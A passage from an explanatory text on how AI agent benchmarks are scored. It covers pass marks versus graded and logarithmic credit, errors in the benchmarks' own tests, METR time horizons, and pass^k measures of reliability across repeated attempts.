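Ten attempts are also too few to test such a forecast closely. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate runs from about 7% to 65%, which includes both the 22% predicted for equally hard steps and a rate twice as high.

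## Where to set the pass mark, and what a pass mark hides

An attack on a test network either reaches its last step or does not, so the evaluator has no pass mark to choose. Many other agent tasks produce a quantity, such as a program's running time or a contest score, and the evaluator has to decide which values count as a pass. That decision affects which models the test can distinguish.

Suppose four models attempt many tasks, and each model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 around its own average. The table gives the share of tasks each model passes at three possible pass marks.

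| Pass mark | Model averaging 40 | Model averaging 50 | Model averaging 80 | Model averaging 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 31% | 69% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 65 | 1% | 7% | 93% | 99% |
| 85 | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% | 31% | 69% |

A mark of 45 separates the two weaker models but makes the two stronger ones look identical, and a mark of 85 does the opposite. A mark of 65 leaves a gap of only 6 points within each pair. The average score doesn't depend on the mark, and it differs by 10 points within each pair.

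### Raising the mark on the same tasks

When a benchmark stops separating the best models, researchers call it saturated and usually replace it with a harder one. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs of eight agent benchmarks and found that much of the saturation came from the scoring.

Dong and colleagues' clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests on optimization problems, where a better solution earns a higher score. They went down the model ranking and started a new tier whenever a model did significantly worse than the current tier's leader. The top ten models fell into three tiers by contest score. When they instead counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and all ten fell into a single tier.

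Nearly half of the runs (47.8%) beat the median human, and the pass mark gave no credit for the margin. Adding partial credit up to the median human did not help, because the leading models had almost nothing left to gain there. Keeping the pass mark and adding credit only for the margin above it restored all three tiers.

Dong and colleagues also tried raising the pass mark to each contest's winning score. For this test, they split the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later.

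| Scoring rule | Tiers, earlier top ten | Tiers, later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass at a mark tuned to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six marks per task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Graded score with credit above the median human | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Setting the pass mark at the winner's score split the newest models into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every task, and 73% of the later ones also scored zero. Setting each task's mark at the level half the earlier models reached still left the top ten later models in one tier. Using six marks per task worked better because a run's score rises with each mark it reaches, and with enough marks the score becomes continuous.

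Across all the later models, the low mark lost much less information. Pass rates at the median human had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the models' contest ratings, compared with 0.94 for the graded score, and the difference was not statistically significant. A developer comparing a weak model with a strong one could therefore have kept the low mark.

With only 40 tasks, the exact number of tiers is also uncertain whenever it exceeds two. Dong and colleagues had to estimate the release dates of 63 later models, although the 32 with verifiable dates gave the same number of tiers. A new version of a benchmark normally both adds harder tasks and raises the pass mark, and the experiment did not test that combination.

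### Credit above the reference

An evaluator who wants to give credit above a reference, such as the median human, needs a scale that continues past it. Dong and colleagues derive one from two requirements. Let J be the quantity a task measures, J_base a baseline that earns no credit, and J_ref the reference.

The score should not depend on the unit, so that measuring in minutes instead of seconds changes nothing. It can then depend only on the ratio x = J/J_base. Credit should also add up when improvements build on each other. If one change doubles a program's speed and another triples it, the program runs six times as fast, and the credit for a sixfold gain should equal the credit for the two changes added together:

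f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

Doubling the speed must then earn the same credit from any starting point. The only continuous functions with this property are logarithms, f(x) = k log x. Choosing k so that the reference scores 1 gives

score = log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)

The formula also works for quantities that should be small, such as running time, because both logarithms are then negative. Dong and colleagues replace scores below 0 with 0 and scores above 3 with 3. The table applies the rule to a program that an expert made twice as fast. Unlike in earlier sections, the table's linear score rises in proportion to the speed-up, not to an error rate.

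| Agent's speed-up | Pass at the expert's level | Linear score | Log score, clipped at 3 | Running time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 33% |
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 times | 1 | 3 | 2 | 75% |
| 8 times | 1 | 7 | 3 | 88% |
| 16 times | 1 | 15 | 3 | 94% |

With a linear score, one exceptional result can outweigh many ordinary ones. On one ALE-Bench problem, contest scores spanned four orders of magnitude. The top two of 40 tasks supplied 79% of the linear score but only 11% of the log score. The linear score put the top ten earlier models in a single tier, and did the same for the top ten later models.

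The log score needs the clip because it divides by the logarithm of the reference's gain, which can be tiny. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark on speeding up real software, one expert patch made the code only 1.001 times as fast. Without the clip, an agent that doubled the speed of that code would score almost 700, and Dong and colleagues calculate that this task alone would make up a third of the total. With the clip, a task can add at most 3/n to the average over n tasks.

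The limit of 3 is a convention, and it affected only 4% of ALE-Bench runs. Dong and colleagues write that the tiers stay the same with any limit of 2 or more, or with no limit, but their results show that the earlier top ten form one tier instead of two when the limit is removed.

Requiring credit to add up is also a choice. Someone who pays for computing time saves half the original cost when a program becomes twice as fast, but only another 6% of the original cost when the speed-up rises from 8 to 16. The log score gives equal credit for every doubling until it reaches its upper limit, so it can rank agents that all beat the expert, but it does not measure how much each one saves. It also works only for quantities with a natural zero. For others, Dong and colleagues use the linear score with the same limits of 0 and 3.

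### Where graded credit adds little

Dong and colleagues applied the same comparison to every benchmark they found with published continuous results for each run. The tiers in the table cover only the top ten models on each benchmark, or all seven for SWE-fficiency.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers, pass or fail | Tiers, partial credit up to the reference | Tiers, credit above it too |
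|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (data-science contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | Not available |

MLE-bench's medal thresholds already separated the leading models. Graded scores separated them less well because some contest metrics have extreme values that add noise. On METR's tasks, few runs beat the human reference, and the published scores stop at that level anyway.

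SWE-fficiency shows that a continuous score can separate models less well than a pass mark. Its official score placed all seven models in one tier, while pass/fail scoring separated them into four. The official score is a harmonic mean, in which the worst results dominate. For example, an agent that matches the expert on one task and achieves a tenth of the expert's speed-up on another has an ordinary average of 0.55 but a harmonic mean of 0.18.

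Many tasks have no quantity to grade. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, and only 18 are graded by comparing a measured quantity with a threshold. Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in a combined sample of 80 tasks from three other benchmarks.

When a task's result is a quantity, a pass mark can hide large differences between models. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of the Terminal-Bench tasks with four models and recorded the measurements that the tests normally discard. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro had statistically indistinguishable pass rates. On a task to speed up a financial calculation, all their runs passed, but Opus's median speed-up was 10.9 times and the other two models' was 1.3 times. Each model ran each task three times, so the results are better evidence about single tasks than about which model is best overall.

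A pass mark also hides the resources an agent used. Among top-ten Terminal-Bench agents with statistically tied pass rates, the median amount of text processed per run varied by a factor of 7.3. For the four agents Dong and colleagues could price, the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47.

### Errors in the tests

Graded credit does not help when the test result is wrong. Researchers from the SWE-ABS project wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software problems discussed earlier, and rechecked patches that had passed. According to Dong and colleagues, 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches failed the stricter tests. At that rate, an agent with an official score of 78% would lose about 14 points, far more than the gaps between neighbouring agents in the ranking, which were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points and at most 1.4 in the top ten.

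The share of passes that each agent lost ranged from 10.8% to 23.2%. Equal shares would have left the agents' order unchanged, but Dong and colleagues estimate that about 2 points of variation between agents remain after allowing for chance, which is more than the gaps between agents next to each other in the ranking.

Among the 30 best agents, the stricter verdicts reduced the top tier from 23 agents to 5 and reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. The better tests identified a leading group but did not reliably rank the agents within or below it.

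The top ten agents together had solved 91% of the tasks, more than any one of them had alone, so the benchmark still contained tasks that at least some of them failed. An evaluator would need more tasks, more attempts or more accurate tests to distinguish between the agents.

Dong and colleagues treat the stricter tests as correct, although such tests can also reject valid patches. They cite an audit of another benchmark, OSWorld, which found that about one in six failed runs should have passed. The maintainers' reviews also showed that code can pass its tests and still be unfit to merge.

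### Reliability as another pass mark

An agent may pass a test on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the evaluator also has to decide how often an agent must pass. METR expresses this choice as a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes.

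Before calculating a horizon, METR turns every result into a pass or a fail. Most of its longer tasks have a target score that the human testers also had to reach. For a group of eight-hour research tasks, the mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives

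80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) lists horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, which is close to that ratio.

The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had measured, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, similar to those of older models. These figures come from METR's original task set, which METR (2026) later expanded from 170 tasks to 228.

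The 80% horizon alone shows no progress, but that may be partly an effect of the curve. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, h and β, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that better results on very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon, even if results on short tasks stay the same. The 50% horizon is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

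Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, which predicted results on unseen tasks better. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI models. If a model's success rate is close to 80% throughout that range, a small change in its results could move its 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

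Kwa and colleagues found that the choice of 50% or 80% made little difference to the estimated rate of progress. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but they doubled about equally fast, every 204 days compared with 207.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons from partial scores, without converting them to pass or fail, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon rose to nearly two hours. They think this overstates what recent models can do, because averaging half marks is easier than matching a person half the time.

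METR mainly reports the 50% horizon because it can estimate this level most reliably. If β is 1, an error of one percentage point in the success rate changes the estimated 50% horizon by about 4% and the 80% horizon by about 6%. But mistaking a 98% success rate for 99% would double the estimated 99% horizon.

According to METR's note, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks for each range of task lengths. This agrees with the 3/n rule above, by which 300 tasks without a failure put the failure rate below 1%. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks have faulty tests. If 2% of tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

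### Success on every attempt

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks can mean that a model has an even chance on every such task, or that it always completes half of them and never completes the rest. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks near that length, failed every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

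The same pattern appears in METR's data, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that the figure would be about 60% if success depended only on the model and the length of the task.

To measure consistency, *τ-bench* (2024), which tests customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. It contrasts with pass@k, the chance of at least one success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p,

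pass^k = p^k

An agent with p = 0.9 succeeds on all of eight attempts with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. To have a 90% chance of succeeding on all eight, it would need to succeed on about 98.7% of single attempts.

Evaluators calculate pass^k for each task and then average over the tasks. The table shows how much this matters for two agents that both pass half of all single attempts. One has an even chance of passing each task. The other always passes a third of the tasks, never passes another third, and has an even chance on the rest, a pattern roughly like GPT-5's.

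| | Even chance on every task | Mixed, like GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Success on all of eight attempts | 0.4% | 33% |
| At least one success in eight attempts | 99.6% | 67% |

Raising the average success rate to the power k can therefore greatly underestimate how often an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. Khanal and colleagues cite a result from *τ-bench* in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks and succeeded on all eight attempts for 25% of the tasks. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been 2%.

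As with pass@k, the unbiased estimate comes from all possible groups of k runs, but here only groups without a failure count. If c of n runs succeed,

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents on 507 business tasks, runs each task 20 times. For a task with 18 successes in 20 runs, the estimate for eight attempts is 35%, while simply raising 0.9 to the eighth power gives 43%, which is too high on average.

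*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only the success rate on one attempt, often from a single run per task, so pass^k cannot be calculated for any k above 1.

The formula requires each run to start from the same conditions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged. If an agent pays an invoice on its first attempt, it faces a different task on the second. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds that runs can share conditions such as the wording of the prompt. An agent that passes eight runs with one wording may still fail when customers phrase their requests differently.

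### Choosing the level for a use

Pass@k is the relevant rate for a programmer who can test every attempt. By that measure, the better agent in the table above is the one with an even chance on every task. A company that lets an agent handle refunds without review needs it to succeed every time, so the other agent is the better choice, especially if the company can find out which tasks that agent always completes and assign it only those.

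METR warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate tasks of that length to the model. It writes that some tasks where mistakes are costly and hard to detect need a success rate of at least 98% before automation is worthwhile. METR's tasks can't establish whether an agent reaches that rate, so a company would have to test the agent many times on the company's own work.

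The reported number also has to match the stated need. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for maintaining industrial equipment, adopts pass^k on the grounds that operators need consistent behaviour and cannot keep retrying. But by default it reports pass^k at k = 1, which is the ordinary success rate and does not measure consistency.

For jobs that combine a minimum standard with a benefit from better work, Dong and colleagues give the example of a bracket that has to carry a load and should otherwise be as light as possible. They score such tasks by multiplying two numbers, a pass or fail on the requirement (1 or 0) and the clipped log score for quality:

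score = requirement × quality

A bracket that breaks scores zero, and a safe one scores higher the lighter it is. Dong and colleagues publish the pass rate alongside this score and keep the agent's cost separate. A buyer who only needs a safe bracket can use the pass rate, while an aircraft manufacturer can compare the weights of the brackets that passed.
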